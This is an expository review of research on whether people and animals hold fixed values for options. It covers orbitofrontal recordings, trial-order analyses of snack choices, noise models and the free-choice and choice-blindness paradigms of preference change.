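In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that these recordings don't show that the brain represents value. They define value as a single number for each item, on one scale that covers apples, oranges and cars. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does.

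Hayden and Niv's main argument is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything else that influences choices, such as attention or arousal, will correlate with value too. A neuron that encodes only the identity of an option can also appear to encode value. If it fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three options, there is a one in three chance that its rates will rise or fall in order of value. Hayden and Niv also point out that most orbitofrontal neurons show no relationship with value, and that some of the rest fire less as value rises.

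Padoa-Schioppa and Cai disagree with Hayden and Niv about the evidence on context. In an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons fired weakly for reward B when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) attribute this to range adaptation, since the range of values on offer changed along with the alternative. Hayden and Niv think the neurons were encoding relative preference. A relative preference results from comparing two options, so it cannot be an input to that comparison.

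They propose instead that people and animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In their example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning algorithms end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 on these actions. These weights produce perfect choices, but they don't record that 2 drops are better than 1 or that the last two actions are equally good.

Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in support. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Later they tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones, although the first could bring only a punishment or nothing and the second only a reward or nothing. This is hard to explain if people store each option's worth on a common scale.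 It is still compatible with a fixed value for each option, if people had stored how good each one was compared with its original partner.

One reply to Hayden and Niv is that interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex changes choices, which a mere correlation between its activity and value would not explain. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) reported such a causal link in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*. In a later experiment, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between juices without altering the value of either offer. That is easier to explain if valuing and comparing are separate steps. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe patients with damage to this region who were more likely than other people to choose food A over B, B over C and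 then C over A.

The causal evidence is less consistent in rodents. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect in a rodent version of the juice task. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that the rodent region may not correspond closely to the primate one, which may partly explain the conflict.

In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) analysed monkey neurons as a population and found separate patterns of activity for value and for choice. Single neurons that respond to both therefore don't prevent the rest of the brain from reading out value.

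Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, offer a different defence of value signals. A person rating a single snack has nothing to compare it with, so the brain needs more than a relative preference to place it on the scale. They simulated a network that computes an item's value from its features. When they matched the network to the weak overall correlation with value seen in human brain recordings, between 50% and 66% of its units fired more as value rose. In an earlier set of monkey recordings, the share was 54%. A network that computes value would therefore produce the mixture of rising and falling responses that Hayden and Niv found suspicious.

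This defence supports value signals but not stored values. Pessiglione and Daunizeau criticise standard choice models, including the DDM, for ignoring where values come from. Their network computes an item's value from its features each time the item appears. Padoa-Schioppa and Schoenbaum also hold that values are computed on the fly. Hayden and Niv's strongest critics therefore defend values that the brain calculates, which reduces fixed-value read-out to the claim that the calculation gives the same result each time.

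### How noisy ratings imitate changing values

Noise in ratings makes it hard to use them to check whether a person's preferences stay the same. Suppose how much she likes each snack is fixed and varies between snacks with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If she always chose the snack she truly liked better, her choices would agree with her ratings on only about 80% of randomly drawn pairs. If her choices contained as much error as her ratings, agreement would fall to 72%. With that much error, two choices from the same pair would also agree only 72% of the time, even though her preferences never changed.

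Polania and colleagues measured this noise by asking people to rate the same foods twice, without telling them in advance about the second round. Participants then chose between pairs of the foods. One experiment had 38 people and 64 foods, and another had 37 people and 61 foods. In both, people chose less consistently between two foods they had rated inconsistently. In the first experiment, this effect was about half as strong as the effect of the difference between the two foods' ratings. People whose ratings varied more between rounds also made less consistent choices overall.

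In one version of value estimation, a person's history with a food shapes its true value, which she has to infer because she doesn't remember every meal. The model also assumes efficient coding, which means the brain represents values most precisely where they are most common. Most participants' expectations leaned towards foods they liked, so the model predicts that they will distinguish between two liked foods better than between two disliked ones.

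The researchers estimated each food's value from the ratings alone, then held those values fixed and adjusted only the amount of noise. This model predicted the choices better than the alternatives they tried. This is a better held-out test of fixed values than the match in the recovery study, because the values came from a different task.

Two ratings per food are not enough to distinguish people whose values change from people with fixed values that they perceive poorly. If a person's liking for liquorice changes from one moment to the next, her ratings and choices will both be inconsistent, just as they would be if her liking were fixed but she perceived it poorly.

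Pessiglione and Daunizeau object to comparing valuation with perception. The angle of a line exists in the world for the brain to detect, but the value of a snack does not, so one part of the brain must produce it before another can perceive it. Polania and colleagues could answer that the brain infers a summary of past experience, which exists independently of the present choice even if nobody has ever calculated it.

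### Are broad values steadier?

In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) asked people twice within minutes about ten life values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They chose life values because earlier research suggests that these change over years, so any change within minutes should come from the measurement.

One group of 101 people ranked all ten values twice. Another 100 people did best–worst scaling twice, in which they picked the most and least important value from each of 11 lists of five or six. A third group of 148 did each task once. Some participants saw the same labels both times, while others saw different ones, for instance "benevolence" and then "helpful, honest, forgiving".

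Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The last column converts tau into the approximate share of pairs of values that a person put in the same order both times, ignoring ties.

| Tasks | Labels | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking twice | Same | 0.55 | 78% |
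| Ranking twice | Changed | 0.31 | 66% |
| Best–worst scaling twice | Same | 0.82 | 91% |
| Best–worst scaling twice | Changed | 0.41 | 71% |
| One of each | Same | 0.75 | 88% |
| One of each | Changed | 0.36 | 68% |

Noise around fixed values would produce this gap between the two methods. Best–worst scaling shows each value six times, so errors partly cancel out, and it allows ties, whereas ranking forces people to separate values they care about equally. In the ranking group, 81% of people changed their sixth-ranked value, but only 54% changed their first. The rankings alone might have suggested that people make up their life values as they go along. But high agreement within minutes doesn't prove that values are settled either, since people can remember what they just answered.

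The effect of the labels is harder to attribute to noise. Agreement in best–worst scaling halved when the wording changed, even though the researchers had shown everyone both sets of labels side by side at the start. Either people don't take "benevolence" and "helpful, honest, forgiving" to mean the same thing, or the wording affects what they think about when they judge. The second explanation is close to the idea that people construct preferences from stable ingredients, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

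These results don't show that broad values are steadier than snack preferences. The students in the 2010 DDM study chose the snack they had rated higher 83% of the time when unhurried, which falls between the ranking and best–worst figures for life values with unchanged labels. But the numbers aren't comparable, because that study left out pairs with equal ratings and compared ratings with choices instead of repeating one task. A fair test would ask the same people about both, using the same method, the same interval and pairs that are equally close in value. Broad values probably do last longer, since eating lunch can change how much someone wants crisps but is unlikely to change how much they care about honesty. Over a few minutes, however, the way people order the values in the middle of their list can look about as unsettled as their choices between snacks.

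## Repeating the same choice: does trial order matter?

Suppose a person's values for crisps and chocolate are fixed, but her choices are noisy, so she picks crisps 80% of the time. If she sees the pair twice, she makes the same choice both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. This probability is the same whether the second showing comes on the next trial or 150 trials later, because each choice depends only on the two fixed values and a fresh draw of noise. Shuffling her trials would therefore lose no information.

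Now suppose she craves salt for half the session and sugar for the other half. She picks the crisps 95% of the time in the first mood and 65% in the second, so her overall rate is still 80%. But two choices in the same mood match 72.5% of the time on average, and two choices in different moods match 63.5%. Since moods last for a while, repeats close together should match more often than repeats far apart.

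### Repeated snacks and repeated gambles

Zylberberg and colleagues ran this test on data that Bakkour and colleagues first published in 2019, in which 30 people chose between snacks in a brain scanner. The pairs that came up twice gave 1,726 repeats to analyse. People were more likely to repeat their earlier choice when fewer trials separated the two showings (p < 0.0001). The analysis allowed for differences between participants and for how far apart the two snacks' stated values were.

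Practice could produce the same pattern by making choices less noisy, even if values stayed fixed. Suppose a person picks her preferred snack from a pair 70% of the time early in the session and 90% of the time late in it. Two early choices would match 58% of the time and two late ones 82%, an average of 70%, while one early and one late choice would match only 66% of the time. Widely spaced repeats would therefore match less often. But if noise had fallen, choices should have agreed better with the stated values towards the end. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Zylberberg and colleagues reported that agreement was, if anything, slightly weaker in the second half, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.32).

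Experiments with gambles remove hunger as a factor and separate the effect of practice from that of the distance between repeats more directly. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed 155 people who chose between 47 pairs of gambles four times each. In a second experiment, 28 people chose between 72 other pairs twelve times each, over three days within a week. On average, two answers to the same question matched 81% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second. In both experiments, matches became rarer as the distance between repeats grew and, as a separate effect, more common as people gained experience.

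Spicer and colleagues also repeated some blocks of questions in exactly the same order and others in a different order. If the few preceding questions were swaying people's choices, repeating the order should have led people to repeat their answers more often. The order made no difference in either experiment. Nearby choices in these experiments are probably alike because of something slower than the influence of the last few questions.

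An earlier version of the distance test gave a similar but more contested result. Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, reanalysed the answers of 18 people who had each faced the same ten choices between gambles 20 times. For each pair of rounds, he counted how many of the ten answers differed. He then shuffled each question's answers across rounds 100,000 times to see what chance would produce. The number of changed answers grew with the gap between rounds for 15 of the 18 people, significantly so for six. When he added a second test, which checked whether the number of changes varied unusually widely across pairs of rounds, eight people departed from independence on at least one of the two. Critics objected that nobody knew how often such tests give false positives.

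### Updating values after every choice

The distance test uses only pairs that come up twice. To use all the trials, Zylberberg and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Reval. It starts from the stated values and applies the value-revision rule after each choice, adding *δ* to the chosen snack's value and subtracting it from the rejected snack's value. It uses the new values the next time either snack appears.

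Here are three updates with invented prices and *δ* = $0.18:

| Event | Crisps | Chocolate | Nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values | $1.50 | $1.60 | $1.40 |
| She takes crisps over chocolate | $1.68 | $1.42 | $1.40 |
| She takes nuts over chocolate | $1.68 | $1.24 | $1.58 |
| She takes crisps over nuts | $1.86 | $1.24 | $1.40 |

Chocolate was initially valued 10 cents above crisps and is now valued 62 cents below them. If the same pair is offered again, the stated values imply a slow choice that could go either way, with chocolate slightly favoured. The revised values imply that the person will choose crisps fairly quickly.

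For each participant, the researchers found the *δ* that made the observed choices most probable. It averaged $0.18 (standard error $0.016) on the $3 price scale. When they let the gain and the loss differ in size, the chosen snack usually gained more than the rejected one lost. They suspect this is because people look longer at what they choose.

The revised values predicted choices much better than the stated values, which had agreed with only 64% of choices. In a regression containing both, the stated values had no detectable effect. The algorithm was tuned to choices, so it should predict them well. Response times are more informative because they were not used to set *δ*. Some decisions that people had made quickly looked hard by the stated values but easy by the revised ones. For all 30 participants, a DDM fitted choices and response times together better with the revised values than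 with the stated ones, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

In the brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that other studies link to value, also correlated with the revised value of the chosen snack, even after the analysis accounted for its stated value. The stated value on its own showed no reliable relationship with activity there, but neither did the difference between the revised and stated values. If people's liking for each snack stayed fixed and their choices measured it better than their prices did, the scans could have shown much the same result, so they add little to the case that values changed.

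To check that Reval does not find changes where there are none, the researchers simulated choices by people whose stated values were accurate and never changed. The estimates of *δ* clustered around zero, and the updates hardly improved the fit. This rules out false alarms when stated values are accurate, but apparent changes could still come from fixed values that people reported inaccurately, because a choice can reveal a preference that a noisy rating missed.

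There is direct evidence that people's stated prices were inaccurate, or at least did not match what they wanted later. Zylberberg and colleagues predicted each choice from the same person's other choices, leaving out repeats of the same pair. These predictions were better than those based on the stated prices for all but four participants. This could happen even if preferences never changed, for example if someone always liked crisps more than her stated price suggested.

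### Running the session backwards

Zylberberg and colleagues therefore ran Reval in reverse, starting from the stated values and working from the last trial to the first. Reversing the three choices in the table above gives the same final prices, because the additions and subtractions are the same. But the values at the moment of each choice are different. In the true order, chocolate is 10 cents ahead at the first choice. In reverse, crisps are 26 cents ahead at that same choice, because the later choices have already moved the prices.

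If values are fixed and the noise stays the same throughout, Reval should fit equally well in forward and reverse order over many trials. This is true even if the stated values are wrong, because Reval can estimate the correct ones equally well in either order. The true order fitted better (p < 0.0001), which is strong evidence against fixed values with fresh noise on every trial.

The reverse order still fitted better than the stated values alone. A reviewer had suggested that this comparison would show whether people were also becoming more precise about values they already had. Zylberberg and colleagues replied that a model in which values wander but precision does not improve produces the same result. They accepted that noisy pricing and the limits of the price scale might also contribute. So the experiment does not show how much of Reval's success comes from correcting bad prices and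 how much from following real changes in value.

Zylberberg and colleagues found the same advantage for the true order when they reanalysed an experiment by Folke and colleagues, in which people saw every pair of 16 snacks twice, but not in data from Sepulveda and colleagues. The 31 people in the Sepulveda experiment alternated between blocks of 40 trials in which they picked the snack they liked more and blocks in which they picked the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that this switching affected values in a way Reval cannot capture. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody can tell from these data whether it is right. *δ* was still larger than in simulations with fixed stated values, but inaccurate prices could explain that.

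### Noise that lasts

Reval describes a pattern but doesn't explain it, so Zylberberg and colleagues built a correlated-evidence DDM as a possible explanation. Every 40 milliseconds, the model samples a value for each snack and adds the difference between the two values to a running total, until the total reaches a bound. Each new sample for a snack usually differs only slightly from the previous one. When a decision ends, the model keeps each snack's last value and continues from it the next time that snack appears.

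In this model, choosing crisps doesn't change their value. People tend to choose crisps when their wandering value happens to be high, and that value still tends to be high at the start of the next trial with crisps, so the choice appears to have raised it. Applied to choices simulated from the model, Reval gave a positive *δ* for every participant and performed better with the trials in their true order than in reverse.

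The true order does best in these simulations because every snack's value starts at its stated price and moves away from it as the person samples the snack. Early choices should therefore agree with the prices better than late ones. Agreement was higher in the first half of the session than in the second, but not significantly. Splitting the session in half is a crude check, and the researchers think it may have lacked statistical power, but a clear decline would have supported their explanation.

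In the fitted model, the correlation between samples one second apart averaged 0.106. That may seem small, but it limits what further deliberation can achieve. Suppose that every sample has variance *σ*² and that any two samples have the same correlation *ρ*. The sum of *n* samples has variance *nσ*² from the samples themselves and *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*² from what they share. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

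variance of the mean = *σ*² [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

As *n* grows, this approaches *ρσ*² and, for any positive *ρ* below one, never falls below it:

| Number of samples | Variance of the mean, *ρ* = 0 | Variance of the mean, *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 *σ*² | 0.190 *σ*² |
| 100 | 0.010 *σ*² | 0.109 *σ*² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 *σ*² |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 removes 90% of the remaining variance in their average when the noise is independent, but only 43% when the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between samples, because averaging doesn't remove the noise they share. A craving for salt that lasts through the whole decision affects every sample in the same way, so the person's choice will reflect what she wants at that moment.

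The formula is a simplification, because the correlation in the researchers' model fades as samples get further apart. Very long deliberation would therefore average the noise away, but people choose snacks within a few seconds. If the correlation fades exponentially and reaches 0.106 after one second, averaging for one second leaves 54% of the variance of a single sample, and averaging for ten seconds leaves 9%. With independent samples every 40 milliseconds, 4% and 0.4% would remain.

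### Biases and habits that look like changed values

A reviewer pointed out that earlier choices might shift the starting point of accumulation instead of the value. A person who has often taken the crisps could begin slightly closer to the crisps bound without liking them any more than before. Zylberberg and colleagues agreed that this might explain their results, and describe their model only as a proof of principle.

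Response times can help to separate the two accounts. Suppose a person likes crisps and chocolate equally, and her decisions have a bound of 1 and noise with a variance of 1 per second. If accumulation starts at 0.3 instead of zero, she chooses crisps 65% of the time, taking 0.77 seconds on average to choose crisps and 1.17 seconds to choose chocolate. A drift rate of 0.31 towards crisps also makes her choose them 65% of the time, but both choices then take 0.97 seconds on average. However, the falling bounds that Zylberberg and colleagues needed to fit the snack data also slow the less common choice, which makes the two accounts harder to separate.

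Habit is another possible explanation. In a task where people collected rewards under time pressure, *Is value-based choice repetition susceptible to medial frontal transcranial direct current stimulation* found that they tended to repeat their previous choice and were slower when they switched. For snacks, though, the habit would have to be a general one of taking a particular snack, such as crisps, and Reval cannot distinguish that from liking crisps. A tendency to press the left key favours crisps only when they are on the left. Remembering "I said crisps last time" could make choices match when the same pair is repeated soon afterwards, but it would not help to predict a choice between crisps and nuts.

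Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested whether people's choices depend on the choice they made just before. Each of 204 people faced the same 12 target pairs of lotteries twice, once after a pair in which most people would take the riskier lottery and once after a pair in which most would take the safer one. People were no more likely to choose the riskier lottery after a risky choice than after a safe one. The average difference on Wilcox's measure was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.008. This is good evidence against a general habit of repeating the last kind of choice, but weaker evidence against slow changes in people's taste for risk, because the design largely determined what they chose just before each target.

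A null result with food is more direct evidence on whether a frame of mind lasts across trials. If people think about health for several trials at a time, one healthy choice should make another more likely. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* found no reliable effect of this kind (p = 0.107). The analysis looked back only one trial and pooled all healthy choices, so people could still have revised their liking for particular foods.

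Response times sometimes show carry-over that choices do not. In *Independent, not irrelevant*, Banavar and Bornstein studied three tasks with 636 people in total and compared each trial's options with those on the previous trial. In choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, choices alone gave no evidence that these comparisons mattered. When the researchers added response times, nearly everyone showed an effect, in both the drift rate and the starting point. In a task with risky and ambiguous lotteries, the effect appeared only in the drift rate. Earlier trials may therefore affect how people evaluate options as well as which response they are ready to make. However, this effect comes from the options on the previous trial, whereas Reval tracks whether people chose or rejected each item.

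### The same pattern without preferences

Judgements about moving dots also depend on earlier judgements, even though the task involves no preferences that could change. This serial dependence occurs in people, monkeys and rodents even when successive stimuli are unrelated, according to *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*. In the training sessions analysed in *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning*, the bias came from trials further back as well as the previous one, and it was still present at the end of the session.

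Perceptual serial dependence is hard to treat as one general tendency to repeat oneself. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the motion of dots and rate their confidence. People leaned towards their previous choice, especially if they had been confident, but away from the evidence they had just seen. Motor habits also matter in some tasks. Judgements of time show serial dependence only when people respond with consistent movements, according to the title of *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses*.

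Demczuk, Clarke and Yousif (2026), in *Serial dependence is a decision-level process, not a perceptual one*, compared different ways of asking about the value of coins. Earlier trials influenced people's estimates of value but did not significantly affect their choices between two options. A coin's worth is a public fact, not a preference, so this experiment cannot settle what happens with snacks. But it shows that whether serial dependence appears can depend on how researchers ask the question.

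A reviewer objected that Zylberberg and colleagues had distinguished too sharply between perception and preference, since drifting attention or motivation could also make successive perceptual choices depend on each other. They added a discussion of this dependence and left open whether it has the same cause in both kinds of choice. They also mentioned preliminary evidence from a task in which people judge both motion and colour. People seemed to give priority to whichever feature had been more useful in earlier decisions. If this holds up, a change much like a shift in attribute weights can produce serial dependence without any change in liking.

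Another reviewer pointed out that all the evidence came from food, which participants did not eat until the end. Zylberberg and colleagues agreed that values might be steadier for goods that do not depend on hunger. The results with gambles suggest that the distance effect, at least, is not limited to food. Outside the laboratory, choosing an item may instead lower its value. Someone who has just eaten a bag of crisps, for example, usually wants a second bag less. The correlated-evidence DDM cannot represent this decrease.

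### Which hypotheses survive

The main snack experiment contradicts the view that people read out fixed values with fresh noise on every trial. Values could still be fixed if the noise persists from one trial to the next. The correlated-evidence DDM combines fixed values with persistent noise in this way, keeping each snack's samples centred on its stated value for the whole session. The disagreement is then partly about words. If a person's samples for crisps run high for ten minutes, one researcher can call it persistent noise and another a temporary change in value. The difference would be substantive only if they disagreed about the cause, such as whether a craving for salt produced the high samples.

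The value estimation account remains viable if estimates carry over from one choice to the next, although they do not in the version by Tajima and colleagues. The idea that preferences are constructed from stable ingredients also remains viable if attribute weights drift slowly, instead of jumping at random as Roe and colleagues assumed.

Value revision also remains possible, and an experiment that controlled what people chose offers some support for it. In *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, 40 people learned to associate cues with outcomes of different value, then chose between a high-value cue and an intermediate one. Later, they preferred the high-value cue they had chosen to another that was equally valuable but had not appeared in the choice phase. The experimenters had matched these two cues in value beforehand, which makes it harder to argue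 that the earlier choice merely revealed an existing preference. Extra exposure to the chosen cue might still account for some of the effect.

Of the three hypotheses, value estimation and value revision both predict that people will become more consistent with practice, the first because they learn their values and the second because each choice widens the gap between the options. Slow drift in attribute weights would not produce this trend on its own, so it cannot fully explain why people in the experiments by Spicer and colleagues grew more consistent. But those people did not get better at picking the gamble with the higher average payoff. In the second experiment, they increasingly picked the one whose worst outcome was less bad, so they may have been settling on a simple rule instead of learning or revising what each gamble was worth to them.

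## Comparing ratings before and after a choice

The trial-order test infers changes in liking from later choices. A more direct method is to ask people how much they like some items, have them choose between two of them, and then ask again. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced this method, the free-choice paradigm, in 1956. In a common version, a participant ranks fifteen art prints, chooses between the two she ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranks all fifteen again. On average, the chosen print moves up and the rejected one moves down.

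Researchers measure the spreading of alternatives by adding the chosen item's rise in rating to the rejected item's fall. If a person rates two prints 7 out of 10, then rates the chosen one 7.5 and the rejected one 6.8 after choosing, the spread is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If choosing only reads out fixed values, it should not affect liking, so half a century of positive spreads looked like strong evidence against that account.

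Psychologists have two main explanations for spreading. One is dissonance, the discomfort Festinger described, which comes from the good points of the rejected print and the faults of the chosen one. The other is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which a person can't see her own liking clearly and infers it from what she did, as she would infer a stranger's. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo, forgets that it was on promotion, and concludes that she must like it. Dissonance is a form of value revision, while self-perception is closer to value estimation, because the shopper treats her own behaviour as a clue. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that psychologists have commonly viewed spreading as dissonance reduction. However, the change could also begin before the choice.

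### How noise alone produces spreading

Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the design produces spreading even when nobody's liking changes. Ratings contain noise, so a person rarely likes two equally rated prints exactly the same, and she tends to choose the one she likes more. Her second ratings contain fresh noise, so on average they show the difference that the first ratings missed. The chosen print's rating therefore rises relative to the rejected one's, even though her liking for both is unchanged.

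An idealised case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a person's true values for the prints have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each rating adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that she rates two prints 8 and always chooses the print she truly likes more.

Ratings as high as 8 are partly luck. True values have a variance of 4 and ratings a variance of 5, so the best guess for each print's true value is 5 + (4/5) × 3 = 7.4. The remaining uncertainty about each has a variance of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. The difference between the two true values therefore has a variance of 1.6, and its average size is

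√1.6 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.0

In her second ratings, the chosen print averages 7.9 and the rejected one 6.9. The gap was zero before the choice, so the expected spread is 1.0 scale point.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated experiments with the same variation in true values and the same rating noise, but also made the choices noisy. They ran the experiment 10,000 times, with 10 simulated participants and 80 items each time. Equally rated pairs spread apart even though the simulated preferences never changed. In the idealised case, adding an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each item's value when the person chooses lowers the expected spread to about 0.67, because she sometimes takes the print she likes less.

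The simulations also reproduced a pattern that had seemed to support dissonance theory. Most of the spread came from the rejected item falling when both items were attractive, and from the chosen item rising when both were unattractive. Dissonance theory predicts this because giving up something good and accepting something bad are the uncomfortable parts of a choice, but noise predicts the same pattern. In the worked case, the two prints were probably overrated the first time, so the chosen one falls by 0.1 and the rejected one by 1.1.

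The same mistake can affect experiments that measure only choices. Chen and Risen discuss a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, A and B. Children who took A then chose between B and a third equally rated sticker, C. They took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had not made the first choice. This difference could appear even if rejecting B did not make the children like it less. There are six ways to rank three stickers, and taking A over B leaves three of them: ABC, ACB and CAB. B beats C in only one of these, so fixed preferences alone predict that children will take B about a third of the time.

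### Pairs with unequal ratings

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that, given noisy ratings and choices that partly follow preferences, the expected spread must be positive. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this general theorem is false. The proof assumes that if a person rates one item *D* points above another, her second ratings will also differ by *D* on average. But part of a gap between ratings is usually noise, so the second gap tends to be smaller. In one of their examples, ratings miss the true value by at most one point, and the ratings 0 and 5 can only come from true values of 1 and 4. So the next two ratings will differ by 3 on average, not 5.

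This shrinkage works against spreading, because people usually choose the item they rated higher. The following figures apply the earlier assumptions, with noiseless choices, to pairs with different gaps:

| Gap in first ratings | Chance of choosing the higher-rated item | Expected spread with no change in liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 97% | −0.40 |

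Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that, under mild assumptions, the artefact is always positive for equally rated pairs. For unequal pairs it can be positive or negative, so they argue that decades of consistently positive results still point to a real effect, unless journals were rejecting the negative ones. This is a weak defence of the older studies, because researchers interested in dissonance mostly used closely rated pairs, for which the artefact is usually positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi themselves recommend better designs.

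### Choosing after the second ranking

Chen and Risen's own remedy was a control group that chose after both rankings, too late to affect them. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Both groups also chose between unfamiliar prints in the interval, so the two rankings were equally far apart. The average spread was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, but the difference was not significant.

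Each student in that experiment made twelve choices and received only one poster, so perhaps no single choice mattered enough to cause dissonance. In a second experiment, with 100 students, everyone expected to receive the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 places (p = 0.06). Dividing the difference in spread by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about 0.15 for the first experiment and 0.38 for the second.

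The spread among students who chose last cannot be an effect of choosing. But it doesn't show that their liking stayed fixed, because people whose preferences drift between rankings would produce the same pattern. Chen and Risen tried to rule out the possibility that rankings measure liking perfectly and only the liking changes. If that were true, the first ranking should not help predict the final choice once the second is known. They reported that it did help.

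Their counts hardly support this. Of the 40 students who chose after ranking the prints twice, 31 ranked the same print higher both times, and 28 of them (90%) chose it. The other nine reversed their order, and eight of them (89%) chose the print they had ranked higher the second time. If the first ranking carried extra information, the students who reversed should have followed their second ranking less often than the others did. Nine students are too few to settle the matter, but these data are compatible with preferences that really changed.

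Wandering preferences can also bias the comparison between the two groups. Suppose that in the worked case the error in a rating is really a temporary preference that also affects choices. Its correlation is 0.5 between consecutive stages of the experiment and halves with each further stage. With Chen and Risen's timing, the expected spread is 0.78 for people who choose between the ratings and 0.89 for people who choose after them, because the later choice reflects more of what has changed since the first rating. The comparison would then understate any real effect of choosing. If the control group instead made the second rating right after the first, its expected spread would be 0.65, and wandering preferences would look like an effect of choosing. Chen and Risen mention drift as a possible reason for the difference in their second experiment, but with their timing, drift should have produced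 a difference in the opposite direction.

Long delays make this control harder to interpret. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people rated holiday destinations before making hypothetical choices, immediately afterwards, and 2.5 to 3 years later. Their ratings had shifted at both later points. Izuma and Murayama object that the control choices came three years after the main ones, so the two sets of choices may have contained different amounts of noise. They add that the study did not report a significant difference between the main and control conditions after the delay.

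### Choices that preferences did not guide

A choice cannot show what a person likes if their liking played no part in it. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* describes an experiment with such choices. People believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read, but according to Izuma and Murayama, the screen showed nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second. The experimenters then told each person which destination they had supposedly picked. People rated these destinations higher than before, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

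This design avoids the artefact, but the evidence from it is weak. The effect was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in only one direction. Critics also question whether picking between unreadable flashes counts as choosing, since the person never compares the options.

Another approach is to mislead people about what they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they preferred it. People noticed only a third of the 120 swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd. Failure to notice that an outcome differs from one's choice is called choice blindness.

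Participants later chose from the same pairs again, this time without any swaps. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time for normal pairs but only 57% for swapped pairs. Finally, they rated each face on its own. They rated the originally chosen face 1.2 points higher than the rejected one in normal pairs, but only 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs. Noise can't explain this difference, because the original choices should still predict higher ratings for the faces people had really preferred.

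When people didn't notice a swap, they repeated their original choice only 44% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, since people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap. The 57% figure avoids this problem because it covers every swap.

Johansson and colleagues also checked whether people came to like the swapped face just because they had looked at it longer. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave 20 people some of the faces they had rejected and had them look at each for ten seconds. These participants repeated 78% of their original choices for those pairs, compared with 62% for swapped pairs in another group of 20. Looking longer may have had a small effect, but it doesn't account for all the change.

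With this method, people held a photo of the face they had not chosen, believed they had chosen it, and gave reasons for liking it. Any of these could have changed how much they liked the face, and Johansson and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the belief from the effect of giving reasons. They favour self-perception over dissonance as the explanation, partly because in another of their studies people's pupils, which usually widen with surprise, did not widen when a swap went unnoticed.

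The results also show that consistent choices don't prove that a value is settled. People repeated 93% of their normal choices, but one piece of false feedback changed many of them. A supporter of value estimation could reply that the faces' true values never changed, and that people used the feedback as evidence about their own taste.

Choice blindness may extend to judgements of AI-written text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of texts, and the experimenters swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the swaps. But some people who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so missing a swap does not necessarily mean that someone has adopted the new preference.

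A less deceptive method, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, pairs one of two equally rated items with something better and the other with something worse. People never choose directly between the two, but they will probably reject the first and choose the second. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artefact returns if the analyst drops the cases in which people choose unexpectedly. The researchers still found spreading when they kept every case, but that analysis counts some rejected items as chosen, so it cannot measure the size of the effect.

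### How large the corrected effect is

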